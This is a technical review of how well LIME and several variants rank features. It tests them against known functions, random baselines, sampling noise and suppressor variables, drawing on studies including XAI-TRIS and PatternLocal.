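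| Decision tree, Diabetes | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Decision tree, Compas | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

LIME's score of 0.52 for logistic regression on Compas is striking because this type of model is one of the easiest to explain. The test had no random baseline, but that score would be no better than guessing if the classifier used half of the features.

S-LIME has no such advantage on decision trees. A tree's output changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and very close copies all get the same output. S-LIME also can't explain text classifiers, since a word can't be partly present.

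In these experiments, LIME tended to find the most relevant features at the widths with the best R². R² is therefore a practical guide for choosing a width, although the best width can differ from input to input. For three inputs to the same neural network, the best widths were 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02.

A surrogate that fits the model well can still give a poor explanation. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) distinguishes fidelity, the surrogate's average error over the whole neighbourhood, from relevance, its error on the inputs that share the values highlighted by the explanation. LIME did better on fidelity than the paper's own method but worse on relevance. One reason is that LIME's surrogate doesn't have to match the model's output at the row being explained.

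R² also depends on the surrogate's inputs. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, LIME's median R² was 0.545 on the original features and 0.620 with its own binning turned on. The second figure is higher, but it measures how well LIME predicts the output from bins, which is a different task.

### HF-LIME: fit across six kernel widths

In *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (December 2025), Shrestha, Dubey and Liu compared three methods across six kernel widths, on five datasets with three kinds of classifier. LEMON keeps LIME's linear surrogate but, like S-LIME, draws its copies close to the row. Their own method, HF-LIME, draws copies as LEMON does but fits a piecewise linear surrogate.

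They measured only fit. For each explained row, they generated 50,000 new points around it and calculated the root mean squared error (RMSE) between the surrogate and the classifier's predicted probability. Nobody checked whether any of the methods ranked the features correctly. The errors for the random forest on Wine, which has 13 features, are typical:

| Kernel width | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
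|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.041 | 0.018 | 0.005 |
| 0.3 | 0.118 | 0.051 | 0.017 |
| 0.5 | 0.185 | 0.082 | 0.030 |
| 1.0 | 0.156 | 0.120 | 0.051 |
| 2.7 (default) | 0.376 | 0.124 | 0.065 |
| 4.0 | 0.545 | 0.120 | 0.065 |

Averaged over all the experiments, LEMON's error was 47 percent lower than LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 64.8 percent lower than LIME's. Most of the improvement therefore came from moving the copies, and the rest came from the more flexible surrogate.

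The test puts LIME at a disadvantage when the kernel is wide. LIME's average RMSE was above 0.5 for four of the 15 combinations of dataset and classifier at the default width, and for eight at a width of 4. Always predicting a probability of 0.5 would give a lower error. LIME probably does this badly because the test points spread out around the row as far as the kernel width allows, while LIME's copies stay within the range of the training data. On Wine, if the features have a standard deviation of 1, the test points have one of about 2.7 at the default width. LIME's linear model is therefore tested in places where it had few or no copies to fit. LEMON and HF-LIME draw their copies from the same distribution as the test points.

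At narrow widths, the errors are small because the classifier's output usually changes little within a tiny region, so even a constant surrogate can have a low error there. A low RMSE therefore doesn't show that an explanation is useful. LIME's best result in the table is at a width of 0.1, the same width at which Gaudel and colleagues got all-zero coefficients for a random forest on Wine. The two experiments used different forests and may have used different settings, so it isn't certain that LIME's coefficients were all zero here too.

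### Regional Explanations: functions that switch between rules

In April 2026, Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, tested whether LIME finds the right features, which is closer to ranking than to fit. They used functions that apply different rules in different regions, so the relevant features depend on the row. The simplest has six independent features, spread evenly from −1 to 1:

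$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x_1 + x_2 & \text{if } x_6 \le 0 \\ x_3 + x_4 & \text{if } x_6 > 0 \end{cases}$$

If x₆ is negative, the relevant features are x₁ and x₂. A second function adds squares and square roots, and a third adds products of features. Amoukou and Brunel ran LIME with its default settings and measured the share of the k relevant features that appeared in its top k, over 50 runs. They excluded the variables that choose the rule, such as x₆, because these arguably matter everywhere.

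They also tested SHAP and their own method, R-LOCO. R-LOCO groups rows for which the same features matter, then measures how much the prediction error in each group rises without a given feature. The comparison had no random baseline, so the table also includes the chance level. There are two versions because the chance level depends on whether the excluded variables could still take up places in the top k.

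| Share of relevant features found | Linear rules | Non-linear rules | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| SHAP | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| R-LOCO | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Chance, rule variables removed | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Chance, rule variables still ranked | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

LIME does slightly better than chance on the first two functions. On the third, it scores just below or just above chance, depending on how the excluded variables are handled.

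Choosing at random among only the features that appear in at least one rule would score 0.50 on all three functions. LIME's scores are close to that, which suggests that it identifies the features the function uses somewhere but hardly distinguishes the ones used for the row being explained.

The default kernel explains much of this. With six features and the default width, if x₆ is negative in the row being explained, copies with a negative x₆ hold only 52 percent of the total weight. The other 48 percent follow the rule that doesn't apply to this row. If x₃ is in its top quartile and x₁ is in the quartile just above zero, their coefficients are 0.48 and 0.17. LIME therefore ranks x₃ above x₁, even with unlimited copies, although x₁ has an effect on this row and x₃ has none.

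A narrower kernel would correct the order of the features but leave too few effective copies. To give the right rule 90 percent of the weight, the width has to fall from 1.84 to about 0.42. At that width, only about eight of 5,000 copies are effective.

Amoukou and Brunel argue that LIME and SHAP both give importance to irrelevant features, even when the features are independent and the calculations are exact. They prove this for SHAP. For LIME they rely on an experiment, where they set the slopes of x₁ and x₃ to zero in the same kind of two-rule function and LIME still gave both features non-zero coefficients. But the function then doesn't use x₁ or x₃ under either rule, and Garreau and von Luxburg proved that such features get coefficients of zero in the limit. The non-zero coefficients must come from sampling noise, unless the paper mislabels the features. The earlier case, where x₃ matters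 for other rows but not for this one, is stronger evidence against LIME.

They also tested the kernel width directly, on a random forest trained on German credit data with 1,000 applicants and 20 features. They set the width to the median distance between applicants and then halved it, which changed the sign of 20 percent of the coefficients.

Some of those changes may have little to do with the width. The median distance between rows is a large width. For 20 independent features with a standard deviation of 1, it is roughly 6, while the default is 3.4. Halving a width that large changes the relative weights of most copies only modestly. Coefficients close to zero can also change sign between two runs at the same width, and Amoukou and Brunel don't report how often that happened.

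## Altered copies and repeated runs: what sampling does to the ranking

The calculations for known functions assumed unlimited copies and a function whose outputs are reliable everywhere. In practice, LIME feeds a few thousand copies to a trained model. The copies can be so unlike real data that the model's outputs on them are unreliable. They are also random, so the coefficients differ from run to run. Making more copies reduces these differences but doesn't make the copies more realistic.

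### Copies that differ from real neighbours

*A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework* (2019) tested whether LIME's altered copies resemble real data. Like Ribeiro and colleagues, Akhavan Rahnama and Boström trained a support vector machine on newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity. They explained all 717 test posts and, for each one, compared n of LIME's copies with the n most similar posts in the training data.

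They used a two-sample test called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a similarity score k for any two texts:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(z,z')} + \overline{k(x,x')} - 2\,\overline{k(z,x)}$$

Here z and z' are copies, x and x' are real posts, and the bars denote averages over pairs. If copies and posts come from the same distribution, a copy is on average as similar to a real post as to another copy, and the result is close to zero. At the 5 percent level they used, about 5 percent of posts would show a difference by chance. They also ran the test on the classifier's outputs for the copies and the real posts.

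| n | Posts where the texts differed | Posts where the outputs differed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58% | 33% |
| 5 | 95% | 29% |
| 10 | 99% | 47% |
| 20 | 100% | 72% |
| 100 | 100% | 99.9% |

They repeated the test on 188 ImageNet photos, comparing LIME's copies with random photos of the same predicted class. Every photo showed a difference, even at n = 50, the smallest value they tried.

For text, this result was almost unavoidable. LIME's copies contain only words from the post it is explaining, while even a very similar post contains many other words, and a test with enough samples will detect that. A difference in outputs isn't necessarily an error, since the correct output for a post with half its words missing may well be different. The test shows that the copies are unusual inputs, but it doesn't show that the classifier handles them badly.

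The published divergence also grows with the number of copies, n, from 0.42 at n = 2 to 87 at n = 500. But MMD² can't exceed 2 if similarities run from 0 to 1, so these figures are probably multiplied by n. Dividing by n gives 0.131 for the photos at every sample size. For the posts, the result falls from 0.28 at n = 20 to 0.17 at n = 500.

Akhavan Rahnama and Boström also measured how closely the surrogate's output matched the classifier's, using the formula 1 / (1 + gap). They judged the scores "not much better than random" but reported no random scores for comparison. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 would average 0.77 on this scale, so a score that looks good could still be poor. Their surrogates were fitted to at most 500 altered copies, though, a tenth of the default for text.

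Surrogates can also be far from the model's output on tabular data. White and d'Avila Garcez (2019), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, examined LIME's explanations of a random forest from its online tutorial that classifies iris flowers by four measurements. In about 20 percent of explanations, the surrogate's output differed from the forest's probability by more than 0.4. They point out that LIME's display doesn't show the surrogate's output, so a user could easily miss the discrepancy.

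The ranking can still be right with a gap that large. Suppose a model with four features outputs 1 if the first two are both in the row's bins, and 0 otherwise. With default settings and unlimited copies, LIME gives those two features coefficients of 0.29 each and the others zero. The surrogate outputs 0.50 for the row instead of 1, but LIME's top two features are the two the model uses.

### What more realistic copies achieve

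LIME's copies of a 24-year-old loan applicant may include one with a doctorate. Cinquini and Guidotti (2022), in *Causality-Aware Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations*, built a version of LIME called CALIME to avoid such combinations. It first estimates from the data which features depend on which others, then trains a regression model for each dependent feature. If education depends on age, a copy with a new age also gets a matching level of education.

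CALIME was compared with LIME and with D-LIME, which uses clusters of real training rows instead of synthetic ones. The distances below are from each copy to the nearest real row.

| Dataset | Distance, LIME | Distance, CALIME | Distance, D-LIME | R², LIME | R², CALIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes | 0.188 | 0.085 | 0.193 | 0.657 | 0.661 |
| Red wine | 0.234 | 0.092 | 0.207 | 0.489 | 0.683 |
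| Image regions | 0.608 | 0.487 | 0.610 | 0.398 | 0.453 |
| Breast tumours | 0.340 | 0.298 | 0.393 | 0.650 | 0.726 |

CALIME's copies are closer to real data on all four datasets, and its surrogate fits better. But each method's R² is computed on its own copies, and a tighter group of copies is usually easier to fit. The D-LIME column is odd because D-LIME uses real rows, which should be at zero distance from the data they came from. Perhaps Cinquini and Guidotti measured distance to a different set of real rows. If so, LIME's copies are about as close to real rows as real rows are to each other, and its distances are not a concern. None of these measures shows whether the ranking is right.

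In *Locally Invariant Explanations*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2023, Dhurandhar, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues ran a test in which realistic copies also didn't make explanations more consistent. They wanted similar rows to get coefficients with the same sign, because it makes little sense to tell one loan applicant to earn more and a nearly identical one to earn less.

Their method, LINEX, draws two random samples from LIME's copies and fits a linear model to each in turn, with a limit on the size of the coefficients. They proved that LINEX gives a feature a coefficient of zero if separate fits to the two samples would disagree about its sign. Otherwise, it uses the smaller of the two coefficients. The proof assumes that the features of the copies are independent.

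These are their results for the iris data. MeLIME generates copies that follow the distribution of the training data, and MAPLE uses real rows.

| Method | Error on neighbouring rows | Change in coefficients between neighbours | Sign agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.132 | 0.319 | 0.646 |
| MeLIME | 0.049 | 0.219 | 0.629 |
| MAPLE | 0.038 | 0.261 | 0.458 |
| LINEX, LIME's copies | 0.052 | 0.044 | 0.802 |
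| LINEX, MeLIME's copies | 0.029 | 0.024 | 0.744 |

Realistic copies made the surrogates much better at predicting the model's output for neighbouring rows, but the coefficients' signs agreed no more often than with LIME. Random signs for three neighbours would score 0.5 on average (0.375 if the row itself counts as a fourth), so MAPLE's score was close to chance. LINEX improved agreement even with LIME's own copies. Its small changes in coefficients are less impressive, because it always chooses the smaller coefficient, which automatically reduces them.

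Much of LIME's disagreement here was probably sampling noise. The iris explanations each used only ten altered copies, which is very few for estimating four slopes and an intercept. On a medical survey with 500 copies per explanation, sign agreement was 0.981 for LIME and 0.979 for LINEX, so LINEX no longer had an advantage.

Only one of these tests compares rankings with both a known reference and a random baseline. In *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models*, Akhavan Rahnama, Galera Alfaro and colleagues explained a model that ranks Yahoo search results. The model adds up a subscore for each of its 100 features, so the subscores served as the reference attribution. They explained the documents ranked second and tenth for 20 queries, and scored the overlap between each method's top k features and the reference's, combined over all values of k.

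| Source of copies | 2nd-ranked, 500 copies | 2nd-ranked, 5,000 copies | 10th-ranked, 500 copies | 10th-ranked, 5,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME's official software | 1.92 | 1.94 | 1.97 | 1.97 |
| Normal noise around the document | 2.36 | 2.44 | 2.21 | 2.31 |
| Latin hypercube (evenly spread values) | 2.34 | 2.46 | 2.23 | 2.31 |
| None (random attribution) | 1.90 | 1.93 | 1.91 | 1.93 |

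The scale is puzzling because random rankings should score about 50 under the published formula, but the methods can still be compared with each other. LIME beat random attributions in all ten comparisons, though only by 0.05 on average. With normal noise in the copies, the margin over random was 0.44. Using ten times as many copies barely changed LIME's score, so sampling noise can't be the main reason it was low.

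LIME's list of the most frequent top-ten features shares none with the reference's list for either document position, while ten features chosen at random would share one on average. The list from copies with normal noise shares six features with the reference's for the second-ranked documents and seven for the tenth-ranked ones.

The new copies may not account for all of the improvement, because the alternative versions also drop LIME's bins, skip its feature selection, and fit a yes-or-no label (whether the altered document would rank above a cut-off) instead of a score. LIME, random attributions and normal noise all scored between 0.18 and 0.22 on a second measure, rank-biased overlap. But the printed formula for that measure has no term for the features two lists share, so those scores are hard to interpret.

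SHAP also scored close to random, at 1.96 to 1.98. For a model without interactions, it should recover each feature's subscore minus its average. The reference apparently doesn't subtract the average, so a feature that adds the same large amount to every document would rank near the top. This mismatch could lower every method's score, but it doesn't explain why normal noise did so much better than LIME.

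### How much the ranking changes between runs

In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) ran LIME 100 times on the same inputs. In their main experiment, a decision tree divided artificial data with eight features into six regions, and three features decided the label in each region. They trained a random forest on the data, explained one row per region, and recorded LIME's top three features in every run.

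The top three varied between runs, but in three of the regions LIME mostly chose the features that the tree used to divide the data, not the ones that decided the label there. For one of these rows, drawing the copies ten times closer allowed LIME to find the right features. A random top three would include 37.5 percent of the right features on average. A run that returned only the dividing features for that row would include none, so LIME could be perfectly consistent and still score below chance. (The dividing features do matter to the forest, so this depends partly on what the reference counts as important.)

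*Stabilized-LIME for Model Explanation* (2021) gives a similar example, in which only three features appeared consistently in LIME's top five over 100 runs on breast cancer data, with 1,000 copies per run. Its method is also called S-LIME but is unrelated to Gaudel and colleagues'. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) identifies an extra source of randomness for tabular data. LIME draws a new value within each bin, so two copies with identical ones and zeros can get different outputs from the model.

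Nobody can tell whether a change in an explanation is real without knowing how much reruns differ. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* calls this difference the noise floor. Its experiment used a random forest that predicts income from US census data, and tested whether explanations for 120 people changed after rounding age to 3, 5 or 10 possible values. LIME used 5,000 altered copies, with its own binning turned off. Its age coefficient typically moved by 0.00226 between two runs on unchanged input, and the table shows the effect of rounding as a multiple of that movement.

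| Possible ages | Equal-width bins | Quantile bins |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.23 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

The effect on LIME exceeded the noise floor in two of the six conditions, both with the coarsest rounding. SHAP's noise floor was much lower, at 0.00036, and the effect on SHAP exceeded it in all six. Without the noise floor for comparison, readers could have mistaken all six changes in LIME's coefficient for real effects.

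Rounding can have an effect even when the value is below 1. The runs with and without rounding used the same random copies, so much of the noise cancels out between them, while the floor compares runs with different copies. The count of two also depends on the number of copies. Using four times as many copies would roughly halve the floor, and if the effects stayed the same, two more conditions would exceed it.

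Sampling noise hardly affected the ranking. Two LIME runs had a rank correlation of 0.944, which suggests that each had a correlation of roughly 0.97 with the ranking from unlimited altered copies. The top three features were typically the same in both runs. Noise this small can't make a good ranking look random.

*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) included a random explainer in a larger comparison. Conti and colleagues took 50 rows from each of four datasets, explained each row 50 times, and counted how many of the top features had attribution scores that stayed clearly apart across runs. For a random forest, LIME did at least as well as the random explainer on every row. SHAP did at least as well as LIME on 74 to 100 percent of the rows, depending on the dataset.

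Their measure of how far apart two features are has a simple form if the coefficients have normal errors with the same standard deviation σ. For a true difference of Δ, it is

$$d = \frac{2\Phi(z)-1}{\Phi(z)}, \qquad z = \frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A score of 0 means the two distributions are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap. With a true difference of 0.5, the score is 0.99 if σ is 0.1, 0.55 if σ is 0.5, and 0.08 if σ is 5.

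More realistic copies don't necessarily make the ranking steadier. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) compares the rankings from ten runs on each of 100 images using Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings agree and averages 0.1 for ten random ones. LIME scored 0.889, while two versions that replace the missing segments more realistically scored 0.852 and 0.723.

### When noise alone can score below chance

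Suppose the true coefficients of two features are 1 and 0.5, and each run of LIME gives estimates b₁ and b₂ with independent, normally distributed errors. LIME's software ranks by size, so the order is right if |b₁| > |b₂|. That happens whenever b₁ − b₂ and b₁ + b₂ have the same sign. If both errors have the same standard deviation, the difference and the sum are independent, and

$$P(\text{right order}) = pq + (1-p)(1-q) = \tfrac12 + 2\big(p-\tfrac12\big)\big(q-\tfrac12\big)$$

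where p is the probability that the difference is positive and q the probability that the sum is. The true difference is 0.5 and the true sum is 1.5, so p and q are both above one half, and so is the result. With a standard error of 0.1, the order is almost always right. With a standard error of 5, it is right 50.5 percent of the time. Equal noise can therefore bring this ranking down to chance but never below it.

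Now suppose the standard error is 0.1 for the more important feature and 5 for the other. The estimate b₁ is always close to 1, so the order is right only if b₂ falls between −1 and 1:

$$P(\text{right order}) \approx \Phi(0.1) - \Phi(-0.3) = 0.54 - 0.38 = 0.16$$

The less important feature usually gets a very large coefficient, positive or negative, and ranks first. Sorting the same coefficients from most positive to most negative would give the right order 54 percent of the time. Noise alone pushes the ranking below chance only if the less important feature is noisier and the ranking ignores signs.

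Under LIME's default settings, the errors are usually similar across features. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020) shows that the variances are about the same for all features if each is present in a random half of the copies, as for images. With the default bins for tables, every numeric feature matches the row being explained in about a quarter of the copies, which also makes the errors similar. For text, LIME is equally likely to delete any word, so noise is unlikely to explain the ROC-AUC of 0.255 on CoLA.

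A change of units can make the errors very unequal. When LIME doesn't bin the features, it standardises them, so each coefficient is the effect of a change of one standard deviation. Converting to the original units divides both the coefficient and its error by the feature's standard deviation. If the two features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.02, equal errors of 0.1 become 0.1 and 5, as in the example. Before the conversion, the coefficients were 1 and 0.01, and LIME ranked them correctly practically every time.

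Rare categories have a similar effect. If one training row in 1,000 shares the applicant's value for a categorical feature, only about 5 of 5,000 copies will match on it, compared with 1,250 for a feature with quartile bins. If the other features make the model's output vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard errors of the two coefficients are about 0.13 and 0.01. If the true coefficients are 0.02 for the rare category and 0.05 for the binned feature, and the copies are weighted equally, LIME ranks the binned feature higher only about 29 percent of the time. The default ridge penalty raises this to about 34 percent, because it pulls the noisy coefficient toward zero.

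### What more copies can and can't fix

The usual remedy for noise is more copies, and *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* describes how to work out how many. The user runs a small first batch, chooses an acceptable width for the interval around each coefficient, and calculates how many more copies are needed. Halving the width takes about four times as many copies.

General guarantees are much less practical. Tan and colleagues proved that LIME's coefficients come close to their limit once the number of copies is on the order of d⁵ × 2⁴ᵈ × e^(4/σ²), times factors for the desired accuracy, where d is the number of segments and σ the kernel width. For 20 segments and a width of 0.25, that is about 10⁵⁸ copies. The formula gives a sufficient number, but LIME can be fairly stable with far fewer copies.

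Choosing the copies more carefully can also reduce noise. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (Chugh, Prasad and Shah, 2026) presents EAGLE, a method that starts with a few random copies and fits a surrogate that estimates its own uncertainty. EAGLE then draws a pool of candidate copies, picks those that are close to the row and have the highest surrogate uncertainty, gets the model's outputs for them, and refits the surrogate. Chugh and colleagues report that EAGLE's explanations agree better between runs than those of several other versions of LIME, on four tabular datasets and on images. Their proof that the coefficients converge to the right values assumes that the model is linear apart from random error, so for other models the coefficients can be stable between runs and still be wrong.

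For example, LIME ranks x₁ and x₂ in the wrong order for the cubic function x₁³ − 3x₁ + x₂, even with unlimited copies, when the row is at the origin and there are four features, no bins and the default kernel width. The table compares this case with the example of unequal noise, assuming that the standard errors of 0.1 and 5 in that example came from 100 copies. The figures for the cubic function are approximate.

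| Copies | Right order, unequal noise | Right order, cubic function |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 45% | 20% |
| 5,000 | 74% | 3% |
| 20,000 | 92% | less than 0.01% |

Sampling more copies corrects the ranking in the noise example but makes it worse for the cubic function. With 100 copies, sampling noise there still puts x₁ first, which is the right order, in 39 percent of runs. With 20,000 copies, LIME almost always returns the wrong order, because that order is correct for the neighbourhood it samples.

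## Images with known informative pixels: when the model uses features unrelated to the answer

An accurate model may rely on a feature that carries no information about the outcome by itself. Several tests on synthetic images count any importance given to such a feature as an error, and LIME does poorly on them. This scoring choice is only part of the reason, since LIME also has trouble with thousands of separate pixels.

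### A feature that only cancels noise

Suppose a model predicts an outcome y that is +1 or −1 equally often. The first feature is the outcome plus noise, x₁ = y + e₁. The second feature is only noise, x₂ = e₂. Both noise terms are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8.

Since x₂ is independent of y, a model that sees only x₂ is right 50 percent of the time. A model that sees only x₁ is right 84 percent of the time. But subtracting some multiple w of x₂ from x₁ removes part of the noise, leaving a variance of

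$$\text{Var}(e_1 - w e_2) = 1 - 1.6w + w^2$$

This is smallest at w = 0.8, where it equals 0.36. The best linear model is therefore x₁ − 0.8x₂, or any multiple of it. This model is right 95 percent of the time.

Here x₂ is a suppressor variable, meaning that it is unrelated to the outcome but a model uses it to cancel noise in another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. A disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure also has a baseline that changes with age, so a good model adjusts for age. A doctor who sees age near the top of an explanation might wrongly conclude that older people get the disease more often, or that the model is broken.

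If LIME explains the model x₁ − 0.8x₂ without binning, it returns slopes of 1 and −0.8. These slopes correctly describe the model. They would be wrong only if read as a claim that x₂ is informative about y.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived the weights for any noise levels in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. The ratio of x₁'s weight to x₂'s is 1 to −c·s₁/s₂, where c is the correlation between the noise in x₁ and x₂, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of that noise. They point out that the weight of the suppressor, x₂, can be more than twice that of x₁ in magnitude. With c = 0.8 and s₂ a quarter of s₁, it is −3.2 times the weight of x₁.

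That comparison depends on units, though. When LIME doesn't bin features, it standardises them, and the two coefficients become √(1 + s₁²) and −c·s₁. The second is always smaller in magnitude, so LIME would rank x₁ first on every row. With the default bins, the order depends on the row. If x₁ falls in one of its two middle quartiles and x₂ in one of its outer ones, the coefficients have magnitudes of about 0.7 and 1.4, and LIME ranks the suppressor first. This happens on about 24 percent of rows.

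Many other methods also give x₂ importance. Wilming and colleagues list plain gradients, integrated gradients, SHAP and counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change that would reverse a prediction. Tests that remove a feature and measure the loss of accuracy do the same, since accuracy drops from 95 to 84 percent without x₂. The Pattern method gives x₂ exactly zero because it replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output, which in this example is 1.36 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

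### LIME on small linear images

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) builds the same problem into 8 × 8 pixel images. The signal, which depends on the class, is a blob in the upper left corner and another in the lower left. A distractor unrelated to the class adds blobs in the upper left and upper right. The upper left corner therefore mixes signal and distractor, like x₁, while the upper right contains only the distractor, like x₂. Correlated noise covers the whole image.

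They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained logistic regressions on them. The reference attribution marked the pixels that contain signal. LIME ran without bins, at its default kernel width, with one feature per pixel. For each dataset, they averaged the absolute values of LIME's coefficients over the test images and scored the result by ROC-AUC.

With no signal in the images, every method scored about 0.5, as expected by chance. As the signal grew stronger, Pattern's median score approached 1, while LIME's quickly levelled off at around 0.6, only slightly above chance, even though the model was already linear. LIME gave the upper right corner about as much importance as the upper left.

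The ROC-AUC may understate how many of LIME's top pixels were right. The settings listed in the article don't include the number of pixels LIME reported, and the software's default is ten. Suppose 20 of the 64 pixels contain signal and LIME's ten include six of them. The other 54 pixels all score zero, so the ROC-AUC is only about 0.60, even though 60 percent of the reported pixels are right, compared with an expected 31 percent for pixels chosen at random.

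### Four problems with T and L shapes

Clark, who had worked on the theoretical paper, extended the test to non-linear problems with two of its other authors. In the benchmark that Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) introduced in *XAI-TRIS*, each image has 64 × 64 pixels and contains one or two tetrominoes, shapes made of four square blocks. There are four problems:

| Problem | What distinguishes the classes | Pixels that count as important |
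|---|---|---|
| Linear | a T in the upper left or an L in the lower right, added to the background | both positions |
| Multiplicative | the same shapes, but they weaken the background instead of adding to it | both positions |
| XOR | both shapes are always present, and the class depends on whether they have the same sign | both shapes |
| Moving shapes | a T or an L in any position, rotated by multiples of 90 degrees | the shape in that image |

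Each problem comes with three backgrounds: white noise, smoothed noise and photographs from ImageNet. In white noise the pixels are independent. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels share noise, so background pixels near a shape can act as suppressors.

The accuracy figures suggest that the models use features unrelated to the answer. On the linear problem, logistic regression got 89.7 percent of images right with white noise and a signal weight of 0.03. With smoothed noise it got 100 percent right, although the signal weight was only 0.02.

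The models were a logistic regression (for the linear problem only), a network of fully connected layers and a convolutional network, which scans the image with small filters. This gives nine problem-model pairs, or 27 combinations with the three backgrounds. Clark and colleagues required an average test accuracy of at least 80 percent. They scored sixteen explanation methods on images that all suitable models had classified correctly.

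They also scored four baselines that never consult the model: random values, two edge detectors called Sobel and Laplace, and the image itself. All importance values entered the scores without their signs. There were three metrics:

- Precision takes as many top-ranked pixels as there are important ones and measures what share of them are important.
- Importance mass accuracy is the share of all importance that falls on important pixels. It doesn't penalise a method for leaving some of them out.
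- The earth mover's score treats importance as piles of earth and measures how far they would have to move to match the important pixels. It is 1 minus that cost divided by the longest distance in the image.

When the importance values are random, the first two metrics equal, on average, the share of the image that counts as important. By a rough calculation that allows for the shapes' blurred edges, this share is about 20 percent for the three problems with fixed shapes and 4 to 5 percent for moving shapes. The earth mover's score has no such simple chance level, so it has to be measured using the random map.

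### Where LIME stood against random values

Clark and colleagues present the scores as box plots and discuss LIME's results only in words. For the linear, multiplicative and XOR problems, they averaged LIME's maps over all correctly classified images and found nothing meaningful in them. They also found that LIME had poor precision in all four problems. This suggests that LIME was close to chance throughout, and they don't describe any problem in which it scored reliably below random values.

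Suppressors can't be the main cause, because LIME's maps also failed on white noise, where the background contains no suppressors. Most other methods beat the baselines on precision in most combinations. LIME did better in an earlier version of the benchmark with 8 × 8 images, so Clark and colleagues suspect that image size is the cause.

The size matters because they ran LIME with the default settings of Captum, a software library with its own version of LIME. Unlike the official software, Captum doesn't divide an image into segments unless the user supplies them. Without segments, every pixel gets its own coefficient, and by default the surrogate learns from only a few dozen altered copies of the image.

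Suppose d pixels all have an equal effect on the output, and each copy replaces a random half of them. If LIME estimates a pixel's coefficient by comparing the copies that keep it with those that don't, the other pixels add noise, and

$$\frac{\text{standard error}}{\text{true effect}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

for n copies.

| Features | 50 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 64 (an 8 × 8 image) | 1.1 | 0.25 |
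| 4,096 (a 64 × 64 image) | 9 | 2 |

With 4,096 pixels and 50 copies, the noise is nine times the effect, so we would expect LIME's ranking to be close to random on any background. Even the official software's default of 1,000 copies would be too few.

Segments would reduce the number of coefficients, but all pixels in a segment get the same importance, so a segment that covers the edge of a shape also gives importance to background pixels. The official software forms segments by grouping pixels of similar colour, and white noise has no such patches.

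Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, tried LIME with single pixels, segments on a regular grid, and a low-rank approximation, which describes each image by a limited number of patterns. They chose LIME's kernel width for each dataset, using up to 200 trials. In their example images, LIME's maps got worse with segments and much better with the low-rank approximation.

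The edge detectors did surprisingly well in XAI-TRIS. With smoothed backgrounds, the Laplace filter beat nearly every explanation method on the XOR and moving-shape problems. An edge detector easily finds a sharp shape on a smooth background, but its map would be the same for any model, even an untrained one. A high score on this benchmark therefore doesn't show that a map describes the model. Clark and colleagues advise caution about the moving shapes, which had to be very bright for the networks to reach 80 percent accuracy.

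### How much suppressors add to the error

Gjølbye and colleagues isolated the effect of suppressors on 8 × 8 images of the XOR problem. They kept the signal strength fixed and gradually replaced white noise with smoothed noise. Every method except their own, PatternLocal, got worse as the share of smoothed noise rose, and LIME fell further behind PatternLocal.

PatternLocal, a local version of Pattern, starts with LIME's surrogate. It then weights real training images by how close they are to the image being explained, and measures how each feature varies with the surrogate's output across these weighted images. A suppressor can have a large coefficient in the surrogate and still have no covariance with its output.

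PatternLocal had less success on brain scans with artificial lesions, where both it and LIME used segments. LIME placed 2.9 percent of its importance on the lesions and PatternLocal placed 3.1 percent, compared with 10.6 percent for integrated gradients. When Gjølbye and colleagues counted only the segments with importance above 0.9, PatternLocal rose to 17.3 percent and LIME fell to 2.4 percent. They included no random attributions, so it is unclear whether LIME's figures are above chance.

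### A correct ranking that scores below chance

Another example from Gjølbye and colleagues shows how a suppressor can push even a perfect description of the model below chance. Three features contain two signals, s₁ and s₂, and a distractor d, all independent and normal with mean 0:

$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \qquad x_2 = s_2 - d, \qquad x_3 = d$$

The class is positive if s₁ and s₂ have the same sign and negative otherwise. A model can recover their product exactly:

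$$f(x) = (x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3) = s_1 s_2$$

The slopes of this function are s₂ for x₁, s₁ for x₂ and s₁ − s₂ for x₃. Gjølbye and colleagues use them to show that local linear methods give importance to the suppressor x₃. If s₁ and s₂ have equal variance, the slopes also determine how a ranking by absolute size would score.

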